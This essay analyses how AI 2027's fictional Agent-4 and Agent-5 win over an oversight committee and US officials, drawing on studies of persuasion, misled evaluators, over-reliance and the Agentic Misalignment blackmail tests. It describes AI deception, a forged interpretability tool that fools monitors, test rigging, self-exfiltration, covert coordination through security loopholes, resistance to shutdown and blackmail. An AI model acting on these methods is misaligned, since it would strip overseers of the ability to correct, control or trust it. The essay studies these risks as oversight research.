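The second decision favored caution. On November 30, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay could grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

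There were incentives on this side too. Pressure on the industry to slow down had mounted in recent months, after AI models appeared to evade human instructions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also listed its shares on the stock market eleven days earlier. The shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), although investors might have been expected to dislike a delay.

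In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that caution can bring a company more lasting benefits. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition doesn't always push toward speed, and a company leader on the Oversight Committee could have had selfish reasons to vote for the slowdown.

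Anthropic gave up fairly little by delaying, though. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The two figures measure different things, since six weeks is how long one training run has to wait, and Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

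Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable models for 14 days after training it. This is closer to what the fictional safety team wants, because it keeps a powerful new AI from helping to build its successor. Lifland calculates that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period of very rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, writes that the offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

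The Oversight Committee would have to give up far more than Anthropic did, because it would have to stop using the AI that does nearly all of OpenBrain's research, with no date for starting again. If OpenBrain made no progress for six weeks while DeepCent carried on, a two-month lead would shrink to under three weeks. Anthropic's delay shows that public pressure and fear can get a company to slow down a little, but it is much weaker evidence that the committee would vote to stop.

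In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability, but he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." His position broadly resembles the fictional CEO's compromise, which is to add safety measures and keep going, but Amodei argues for his openly and wants laws that would bind his own company.

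In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley defends this kind of reasoning with some rough numbers. Suppose a company thinks that things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and only a 60% chance if somebody else does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The argument works for one company, but several can believe this about themselves at once, and then they all race. It also depends on the 80% estimate, which the memo about Agent-4 should have lowered sharply for OpenBrain. The committee's real mistake in the race ending may be that it kept using the old estimate.

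### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. According to a photo caption in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the letter came after an extensive security incident at OpenAI.

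Fear of the technology is evidently common inside the companies that build it, so the four votes against Agent-4 in the race ending and the six in the slowdown ending are believable. But the signers ask for tools that would let everyone slow down together, not for their own employers to stop alone. They explain that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, says no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

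If a few of these people sat on the Oversight Committee, some of them could believe the whole memo and still vote to keep Agent-4, because the only alternative is a pause by one company. AI 2027 mostly attributes the vote to members finding the evidence weak. Judging by the letter, even stronger evidence might not have been enough without some way to hold DeepCent back as well. However, signing a letter commits people to little, and those who feel strongly are the most likely to sign.

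### A version in which Agent-4 fights back

Agent-4 does argue its case in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario written with help from the AI 2027 team. Here OpenBrain has two American rivals, both only a month behind at the start of 2027. Agent-4 foresees that OpenBrain may catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The memo leaks in October, as in AI 2027, but the President then orders Agent-4 and a rival company's AI, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment.

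Agent-4 cheats by removing the most damning records beforehand and drawing attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behavior, and the human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still shuts Agent-4 down because it judges the AI more likely than not to be misaligned. Agent-4 fails to prevent this, although it has far more chance to influence the decision than it does in AI 2027.

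The difference probably depends largely on whether another AI of similar usefulness is available. In the later scenario, the Americans have Elara-3, which is close enough to Agent-4 that they can give up one and still have the other. The committee in AI 2027 could only go back to Agent-3. The later scenario also assumes a somewhat more competent US government, so the spare AI doesn't explain the whole difference.

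The scenario relies more on persuasion after the shutdown. In November Agent-4 leaks copies of itself onto the internet and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It says the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It admits that the leaders have reason to distrust it, but says they have more reason to distrust Washington and warns that countries without its help will fall behind. The United States responds with sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, cautiously and for minor tasks.

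That letter appeals to a fear of American power that these governments already had, so a competent diplomat could have written it. But Agent-4 also runs tens of thousands of disguised accounts to spread the same story and secretly helps hackers and terrorists so that governments will want an AI to fight them, which a diplomat could not have done. Agent-4 relies on persuasion much more here than in AI 2027's committee vote, and with less success. By late November, it and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and in December they settle for three-quarters of outer space.

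## How Agent-5 wins autonomy from the Oversight Committee

In the race ending, Agent-4 uses the weeks after the 6–4 vote to design its successor, Agent-5. After some debate about alignment and control, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 soon works out how to build a successor loyal to itself without the humans noticing. It then wants more autonomy, and the committee gives it some within the month.

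### What the committee sees

Agent-5 learns from the company's Slack messages and email what evidence would make the committee stop, and it makes sure none turns up. It also learns what would make the committee trust it more, and it quickly supplies that in polished form.

OpenBrain's older models are supposed to catch misbehavior by Agent-5. But Agent-5 is cheaper and faster to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI, so the badly outclassed Agent-2 does most of the monitoring. Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. People can still read all the code but can't understand it.

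OpenBrain's alignment team remains suspicious. When people ask Agent-4 to explain its research, it pretends that the work is beyond human understanding and gives needlessly confusing answers. The team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores, as it has many others. Agent-5 doesn't need to silence the team, because the team has found nothing to confirm its suspicion.

Agent-5 then shows what it could do with more freedom. Its copies produce prototypes for better power plants, better datacenters and very profitable products. It could lobby Washington on OpenBrain's behalf. Working with the military, it could develop weapons, carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race outright. The jubilant committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas but leaves the monitoring system in place, which probably makes the decision feel safer than it is.

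The AI Futures Project remarks that persuading the Oversight Committee to give Agent-5 autonomy "isn't a particularly difficult" task. Nothing bad had happened since the committee decided that things were probably fine, and China was only a few months behind.

Two of those reasons are weaker than they sound. AI 2027 says the committee made up its mind "months ago", but the White House only created the committee in October, so the clean record covers only a few weeks. It is clean partly because Agent-4 became more careful after the vote. DeepCent is also now three months behind instead of two, so the United States has more room for caution than it had in October. A sharp committee member would raise both points, but the members who won the October vote have little reason to reopen it, and those who lost have no new evidence to show them, so the remark still seems right.

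### The fake interpretability tool

Agent-5 also offers reassurance through a tool that appears to read an AI's thoughts, which the scenario describes only in a footnote. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless, so anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

The committee has some reason to trust such a tool, because people normally check an instrument on cases where they know the answer. If a thermometer is right in ice water and in boiling water, people can place some trust in its readings between those temperatures. But that reasoning assumes that the instrument's maker has no stake in the readings, and Agent-5 has a large stake in what its tool shows.

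OpenBrain also has no genuine mind-reading tool to compare it with. In October its best instruments were crude probes that raised false alarms. Agent-4 has since come to understand its own workings in depth, and it used that understanding to build Agent-5. Only these two systems know enough to make a genuine tool, and they also have the strongest reason to make a fake. In an appendix, the AI Futures Project suggests that Agent-4 chose to research its own workings partly because people would struggle to follow the research.

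If Agent-5 had only a typical lobbyist's charm and skill in argument, it could still build the tool. The presentation would be duller, but a design for a better power plant needs little salesmanship. Only the offer to help OpenBrain get through the bureaucracy would lose much of its appeal.

Working out what would alarm each member of the committee takes political skill, but there are only ten members, and a competent lobbyist with access to the company's email could make a decent list. Hiding everything on that list from the committee is much harder, and charm helps little with that.

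Weaker engineering, by contrast, would probably ruin the plan, so the superhuman skill this plot turn requires is technical forgery. A fake tool that failed a single test case would be worse for Agent-5 than no tool, because it would give the alignment team the finding it lacks.

### How much a chosen test can do

*Bayesian Persuasion*, by the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), asks how far someone can sway a perfectly rational person just by choosing what evidence she gets. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation and convict 30% of defendants if the investigation were perfect.

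The prosecutor, though, decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. The investigation that gets him the most convictions points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. So 60% of defendants look guilty, and the judge convicts them all, but only half of them are guilty. She does this even though the prosecutor reports the result honestly and she knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation.

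The same arithmetic applies to an AI that wants approval. Suppose, for illustration, that the committee thinks a system is 60% likely to be safe and will approve it at 80%. The AI designs a test that every safe system passes and that a share *f* of unsafe systems also pass. After a pass, the chance that the system is safe is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*f*)

This equals 80% when *f* is 37.5%. Out of 100 such systems, all 60 safe ones pass, along with 15 of the 40 unsafe ones.

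| What the committee relies on | Safe systems approved, of 60 | Unsafe systems approved, of 40 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| A perfect test | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| A test the AI designed, with the design known to the committee | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| A forged test that the committee believes is perfect | 60 | 40 | 100% |

A human lobbyist could achieve the 75%. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their theory to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund. They also mention tobacco companies, which can commission imprecise research on smoking but may find it costly to distort the results afterward.

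Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide a result once it is in. They also prove that a sender who is free to hide or misreport information can do no better against a rational receiver who understands the situation. So neither honest test design nor eloquence can get Agent-5 past 75%. To reach 100%, Agent-5 has to make the committee believe something false about the test, which it does with the fake tool.

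Real committees are less rational than this imaginary judge, and a charming AI could take advantage of that. The theory also holds the stakes fixed, while Agent-5 raises them. The more the members want its prototypes and fear China, the less certainty they will demand. If they required 70% certainty instead of 80%, an openly designed test could get approval about 86% of the time, and if they required only 60%, they would approve without a test.

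When an audience already leans towards what a persuader wants, the persuader does best to reveal nothing that could change the audience's mind. The committee's default in November is to keep using Agent-5, so Agent-5 only has to stay silent to remain in use. It needs new evidence because it is also asking for new powers. This fits the story well, since Agent-5 suppresses alarming evidence and manufactures reassuring evidence.

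A wiser committee would account for possible forgery. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* extends the theory to reports that the sender may have corrupted without the receiver being able to tell. Suppose the committee's test is perfect unless Agent-5 has rigged it to pass everything. If the members think there is a one-in-three chance that it is rigged, they should still be 82% sure that the system is safe after a pass, which is enough for approval by their own standard. They should refuse only if they think the chance of rigging is more than 37.5%.

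The doubters' case requires a lot of suspicion of a tool that has never been wrong. They have to make forgery seem a serious possibility, even if they don't have to prove it, and Agent-5's skill in argument could matter here. In the story, Agent-5 hardly has to argue, because the tool's perfect record makes the doubters seem unreasonable.

### Choosing what to emphasize

A facilitator who has run several AI 2027 exercises has argued online that a misaligned AI could do a great deal with methods short of forgery, such as selective emphasis and a few well-placed lies. For example, an AI might want a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The AI accuses the adviser itself, and the politician's chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been surprisingly absent lately. A think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents write in to complain about the same issue. When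 the politician asks for the other side of the case, he or she gets the weakest version of it. Half a dozen sources seem to agree, but all of them lead back to the same AI. The facilitator doesn't think such an AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but doubts it would need to.

A skeptical reader replied that human technical advisers are often misaligned too. They exaggerate the threats in their own field and bring their politics into their work, and democracies have survived them. The reader asked what catastrophic thing AIs could convince people of that ordinary human advisers could not.

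The facilitator had no particular guess, but thought that many individually harmless decisions could add up to a catastrophe. The facilitator also thought that human advisers had done limited damage because each reached few decision-makers, and those decision-makers still did most of the important thinking themselves. The skeptic agreed that very capable AIs would tempt people to defer to them on every question of strategy, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word because the temptation would come from the AIs' competence.

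Agent-5's dealings with the committee provide a fairly concrete answer to the skeptic's question. OpenBrain's executives can choose what to emphasize, as they did in October, but they can't build a false instrument that passes every check or keep every inconvenient result in the company from surfacing. Agent-5 can do both, so it can get the committee to give it real power while it works against them. A human adviser with the same message would at some point have to ask the committee for trust, and somebody could ask for proof.

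But the skeptic seems right about the word, since the committee would be hardly any safer if it refused to talk to Agent-5.

### Experiments on misled evaluators

Agent-5 may not need to forge anything, since people may approve wrong work simply because it looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would score well.

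The experiment used two small models, both weak by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups judged work from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

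Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On the reading questions, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterward. With a second, more general scoring method, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Approval of incorrect programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, although the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models invented better evidence, contradicted themselves less, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests people tended to try.

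Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar one to catch a model with a deliberately planted flaw, and it had worked almost perfectly, but on the new models the detector did little better than guessing. Nobody had rigged it, so a committee could wrongly trust a detector because it had worked on a known case, even if Agent-5 did nothing to mislead them.

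Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the original study's training. The code cut the reading passages so short that in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the system that scored its answers did so without the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing instead. The critics repaired one of the three setups, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the model raise its score at the expense of the truth.

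The critics did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain any model for the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human approval gives a model some incentive to mislead. Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading models by accident. It does much less to weaken the finding that people approved more of the wrong answers when those answers came with better arguments. That finding matters more for Agent-5, because Agent-5 misleads the committee on purpose.

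The evaluators in that experiment had only a few minutes, while the committee has weeks, but the extra time may help less than one would hope. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI they knew was usually but not always right. In one, participants did their own research online and afterward were more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Neither study found an overall advantage for the oversight methods it tested, although showing people arguments for both answers improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

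The researchers also reanalyzed earlier work that was more hopeful about simple oversight methods. They found that human judges had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as AIs improve. By November 2027, the Oversight Committee has almost none of that advantage left. Its members know that Agent-5 is usually right and have a lot to lose if it is wrong this time, so investigating for themselves could easily make them more confident that it is right.

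All these studies used tasks with a known correct answer and evaluators with no stake beyond their pay. A government committee has staff, rivals, and members with careers to lose, so it would probably check more carefully than a paid reader with three minutes. But its task would be much harder than a reading test, and the AI would be trying to deceive it.

### A second source of evidence

In November, the committee is vulnerable because all its evidence comes from inside OpenBrain, where Agent-5 can influence it. An independent source would help if it were good enough and the committee listened to it.

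Suppose an outside evaluator also checks the 100 systems, clearing every safe one and catching half of the unsafe ones. If the committee relies on a forged test and stops whenever the evaluator objects, the number of unsafe systems it approves falls from 40 to 20. If the test is openly designed, the evaluator may not help. An AI that knows how good the evaluator is can make its own test more lenient, so that 30 unsafe systems pass. The evaluator catches half of them, and the committee approves 15, the same number as without the evaluator. In this example, the evaluator has to catch more than 62.5% of unsafe systems to reduce that number.

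Outside evaluators are therefore most valuable against forgery, which Agent-5 depends on. The hard part is getting the committee to stop when an evaluator objects. Members who believe the mind-reading tool is perfect will tend to think the evaluator is mistaken, much as OpenBrain's leaders dismissed the probes in October.

Real companies have begun to give such people access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, which are the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in ways METR had anticipated in its updated review.

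METR made its assessment for the pilot over four weeks, from mid-February to mid-March. It states that no redaction hides anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

Published findings from outsiders who have examined a company's best models are much better evidence than anything the fictional Oversight Committee has in the race ending. The company can't easily ignore them, and an AI that wanted to control the evidence would have more people to deceive. In the slowdown ending, outside researchers help to expose Agent-4.

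But outside evaluators have to understand what they find. METR can learn a lot from today's chains of thought because people can read them. People can't follow Agent-5's reasoning, and even with full access to it, evaluators would face the same code that OpenBrain's own staff can read but not understand. They would need AI help, and if that help came from Agent-5 or related models, the evaluators would not be an independent second source. A four-week assessment would also be out of date before it was finished if a month brought several years' worth of progress.

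Another second source would be an AI that watches the first one. *LLM Wardens* (2026) tests a "warden", a separate model that follows a conversation and privately warns the user when the other AI may be manipulating them. The warden sees everything the user and the other AI say, but not the other AI's private reasoning. This would be useful against an AI that wins people over by talking. But the committee is relying on a misleading tool, and a warden that saw only the conversation would see Agent-5 accurately describe the tool's excellent test results, which would give it little reason to warn anyone.

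### China's offer of a pause

In October, opponents of a slowdown told the committee that a treaty with China was an extreme and unlikely hope, but China asks for one in November. Its General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their case for misalignment.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders persuade the President to refuse by asking why the United States should stop while it is winning. The scenario doesn't describe Agent-5 as present, and any lobbyist could have made the same argument, so the decision doesn't require a persuasive AI.

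Agent-5 probably still contributes. The leaders think they are winning partly because it has just shown them how they could win. Without the prototypes, though, OpenBrain would still be three months ahead and have the same commercial and patriotic reasons to continue.

A pause would have had serious drawbacks, but it was feasible. In an appendix on verification, the AI Futures Project says that an agreement to turn off the chips would be the easiest kind to check, because inspectors would only need to confirm that the machines were off. Each country would suspect the other of hiding some chips, but a hidden cluster with 5% of the old computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, which might be tolerable for a while. Over a longer period, the agreement would favor whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

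The scene is weak because the President meets so little resistance. Diplomats, intelligence agencies and Congress would normally argue for weeks over an offer like this, and the public favors talks, yet the story shows no such debate. A President could plausibly refuse in the end, but it is harder to believe that he would do so with a nod.

The forged evidence may do more damage here than the prototypes. The best reason to accept China's offer is that the American AI might be misaligned, and the fake tool has persuaded OpenBrain's leaders that the AI is aligned. The General Secretary, who hasn't seen the tool, has heard a case for misalignment and is frightened. He is also losing the race, which makes it easier for him to take the danger seriously.

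## How senior officials come to rely on Agent-5

By December 2027, the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly, and nearly all of them do for hours every day. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials and knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government. The AI Futures Project writes that December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

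Officials hand over influence through thousands of small decisions to ask Agent-5 one more question, with no committee vote or other single moment at which somebody could have refused. The substitution test therefore has to be applied to their reasons for continuing to ask. Agent-5 gives useful advice, their rivals use it too, and they grow attached to it. Agent-5 also persuades them, and it may coerce one or two.

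### Usefulness and rivals

In the scenario, Agent-5 is like the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times normal speed. It explains complicated issues better than any human and finds better ways for officials to reach their goals than they could themselves. Almost all of this would still be true if Agent-5 had only a typical lobbyist's political skill, because a cabinet secretary who has to understand a budget quickly will use a tool that can explain it, even if its manner is dull.

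Officials with secrets to protect might hesitate to use Agent-5, so OpenBrain runs separate groups of copies on extra-secure computers and trains them not to reveal what they learn. But Agent-5 has built in subtle loopholes that let those copies pass crucial secrets to the other copies. Like the fake interpretability tool, the loopholes took engineering skill rather than persuasion.

Some people still refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them luddites if their reasons are ideological and dinosaurs if they aren't, while Agent-5 stays gracious. Rivals who use it then outperform the holdouts. This competition doesn't require the AI to persuade anyone, though the scenario has it take effect a little too quickly. A general can lose influence within weeks to a colleague with better briefings, but a senator with four years left in a term can hold out longer.

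Real politicians have started using AI. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he uses AI tools, according to Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Quando il politico consulta ChatGPT* (2025). *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Larreal, 2026) reports that some Democrats want their party to use more AI-made content because they think the party has been slow to adapt to social media, which is a mild form of competitive pressure.

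In November 2026, Downing Street said that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a speech before Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave it, but that nobody had used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*). A government that feels it has to say this still finds the habit slightly embarrassing. In AI 2027, a year later, people are embarrassed if they don't use AI. Attitudes would probably change that quickly if the tool were as good as Agent-5.

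### When the advice is wrong

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept incorrect AI advice and under-reliance when they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition in which the ideal is to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly. Recent experiments suggest that most people are not very good at this.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people short puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports that they consulted it more than half the time. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Using the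 assistant made people more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which Wharton Executive Education (2026) explains as accepting an AI's answers uncritically instead of reasoning for oneself.

Their third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. Half the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and found out immediately whether each answer was right. This half rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). Officials have much more than 20 cents at stake, but a cabinet secretary doesn't find out immediately whether a clause in a trade agreement was a mistake.

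*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another set of five experiments, in which the AI was usually wrong on the questions asked, so relying on it couldn't count as sensible delegation. Without AI, people said "I don't know" 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 3% and 9%, and people were about two and a half times as confident. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures only to 8% and 16%, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. In a government, officials' reluctance to say "I don't know" could do more harm than the wrong answers, because admitting ignorance often leads people to look for a second source.

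Expertise helps people avoid an AI's mistakes, but less than one might hope. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made tutoring decisions while seeing an AI's suggested answers. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%.

Agent-5's charismatic video avatar might make officials rely on it even more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was correct three-quarters of the time. With a richer interface rather than a plainer one, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of cases versus 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%). The study found no sign that the richer interface helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. It made them more compliant overall, which would help an AI with bad intentions.

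Agent-5 is more dangerous than the AIs in these experiments because its advice is nearly always excellent, so officials are right to follow it most of the time, and the harm comes from a slant that nobody can measure. The experiments are good evidence that people will let an AI do their thinking, but weaker evidence that an entire government would miss a slow betrayal.

### Losing a friend

In AI 2027, losing Agent-5 would feel as disabling to its regular users as losing a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. Agent-5's usefulness is enough to explain the comparison to a laptop. The sense of abandonment does depend on charm, which the substitution test removes, but people have already felt this way about chatbots that were far from superhuman.

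On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. People liked the model's warmth, though it had no special political talent. OpenAI had withdrawn one version of it that spring for flattering users too much.

Despite users' attachment to GPT-4o and new protests, OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about one user in a thousand still chose it on a given day. A small, devoted group can delay a decision but may not be able to stop it. The group devoted to Agent-5 is also very small, but it consists of the people who would have to order the shutdown.

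Attachment to Agent-5 matters more for keeping it in place than for getting it there. Nobody in the scenario tries to remove it in December. If somebody did, a less lovable Agent-5 would have fewer defenders, but officials would still have to explain how they planned to do their jobs without it.

### Shaded advice and favors

Once officials depend on Agent-5, it starts to influence them, partly by adjusting its advice and partly by trading favors. As any competent lobbyist would, it might tell an official that a certain senator could be willing to support the official's agenda in return for help with an issue she cares about.

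An ordinary AI can shift people's decisions with ordinary advice. In an experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 employed South Korean adults each chose a pension portfolio, received either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI, and could then revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Participants combined the AI's advice with their own judgment. Two leading models also gave substantively different recommendations when given identical information, so AI advice can push people in different directions even when nobody intends it to.

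A single push of 37% leaves most of a decision with the human, but Agent-5 advises the same people every day. Suppose, for illustration, that an official starts some distance from the policy Agent-5 wants and moves 37% of the remaining way after each conversation. After *n* conversations, the share of the original distance left is

(1 − 0.37)ⁿ

After five conversations, this is about 10%. Real officials' convictions and constituents would pull them back, so they would drift more slowly and might stop well short of the AI's position. Still, the calculation doesn't require the adviser to be unusually charming.

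Apart from its skill, Agent-5 benefits from officials' belief that it works for them. They discount what a lobbyist tells them because they know who is paying, but they see no reason to discount Agent-5's advice. A few critics notice that it seems to play down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, but the evidence is circumstantial and nobody important listens.

The favors also rely on Agent-5's reach, since it can advise a senator, her rival and the general she is about to question. The substitution test doesn't change that reach, so the favors still pass the test. If Agent-5 were a single lobbyist in every respect, its trades would be ordinary Washington lobbying, which wins some votes and loses others. The story therefore requires superhuman coordination but not superhuman eloquence.

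The scenario may also depend on a weak government. Kokotajlo has said that AI 2027 depicts an incompetent government captured by corporate lobbyists, and that a competent one would behave differently. This fits the claim that a typical lobbyist's skill would suffice, but limits it to governments that lobbyists can capture.

### Safer-3 and the President

In the slowdown ending, people also come to rely on a superhuman adviser, Safer-3. By February 2028, OpenBrain's CEO consults it on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Its 400,000 copies think at 75 times human speed and always have full reports ready on the 100 questions they expect to be asked next. Given a nation's resources, it could easily outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns.

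When the President asks for a way forward, Safer-3 sets out three strategies. The United States can do nothing and let China overtake it. It can race ahead until it is strong enough to crush China or destroy its government from within, at the risk of nuclear war. Or it can make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants. After talking to his advisers and the Oversight Committee, the President chooses to race ahead. This strategy is labelled "We win, they lose", a phrase the scenario borrows from the investor Marc Andreessen.

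Safer-3 seems to have seen good reasons for the third option. According to a footnote, it still worries about "unknown unknowns" that could cause humans to lose control of its successors, and it thinks more room to proceed cautiously would reduce this risk. It is persuasive enough to push for that but, as far as the story shows, doesn't. The President relies on it for analysis and then makes a choice that Safer-3 might well not have made.

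He also has many reasons for that choice that don't depend on AI persuasion. In 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read AI 2027, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. A politician who already thinks this way doesn't need an AI to persuade him to race, and he may keep racing even if an honest AI advises against it.

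An official can depend on an adviser without being steered by it, and the adviser's persuasive ability doesn't determine which is happening. Safer-3 and Agent-5 are both far more persuasive than they need to be, but they have different goals, which the President can't observe. Occasionally overruling the adviser is weak evidence that he isn't being steered, because Agent-5 could give way on matters that don't affect its goals.

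Even honest advice has some influence on a decision through the options it offers. Safer-3 describes the first strategy as getting "outraced by China", which few presidents would choose. The list also has no separate option for moving more slowly without a deal. A careful human civil servant might have written the same list, but fewer people will bother to write a second one when the adviser is this good.

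In the slowdown ending, every member of the Oversight Committee, along with staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. This safeguard would have hindered Agent-5. The members adopted the rule to stop one another from plotting, but it would also expose an AI adviser that told two people different things. Agent-5's favors depend on private conversations, so a rule like this might do more good than teaching officials to resist charm.

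### Blackmail

Coercion plays a small part in the story. In December, Agent-5 mostly follows the rules and does something nefarious only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. The scenario's example is "maybe blackmailing an especially recalcitrant official". Without the blackmail, Agent-5 would have one more opponent but probably the same influence.

One critic of the scenario asks why Agent-4, a large group of superhuman minds, doesn't bribe or convince key leaders while it has the chance. AI 2027 at least explains why Agent-5 holds back. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December, but humans could still shut it down, and it cares much more about reliability than speed. Anyone it blackmailed would know what it had done and resent it, so a patient AI would avoid blackmail if advice and favors were working.

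Blackmail takes little political skill or charm. J. Edgar Hoover kept secret files on politicians, which probably helped him stay in charge of the FBI for decades. Agent-5 has better access to secrets than Hoover had.

Real models have attempted blackmail in tests. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, studied 16 leading models from several companies. In its best-known experiment, a model managing a fictional firm's email read messages revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of trials.

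The researchers had built the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and they knew of no such blackmail in real use. In a version where Claude had to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it said the situation was a test. The difference makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as play-acting, though it doesn't settle what Claude believed.

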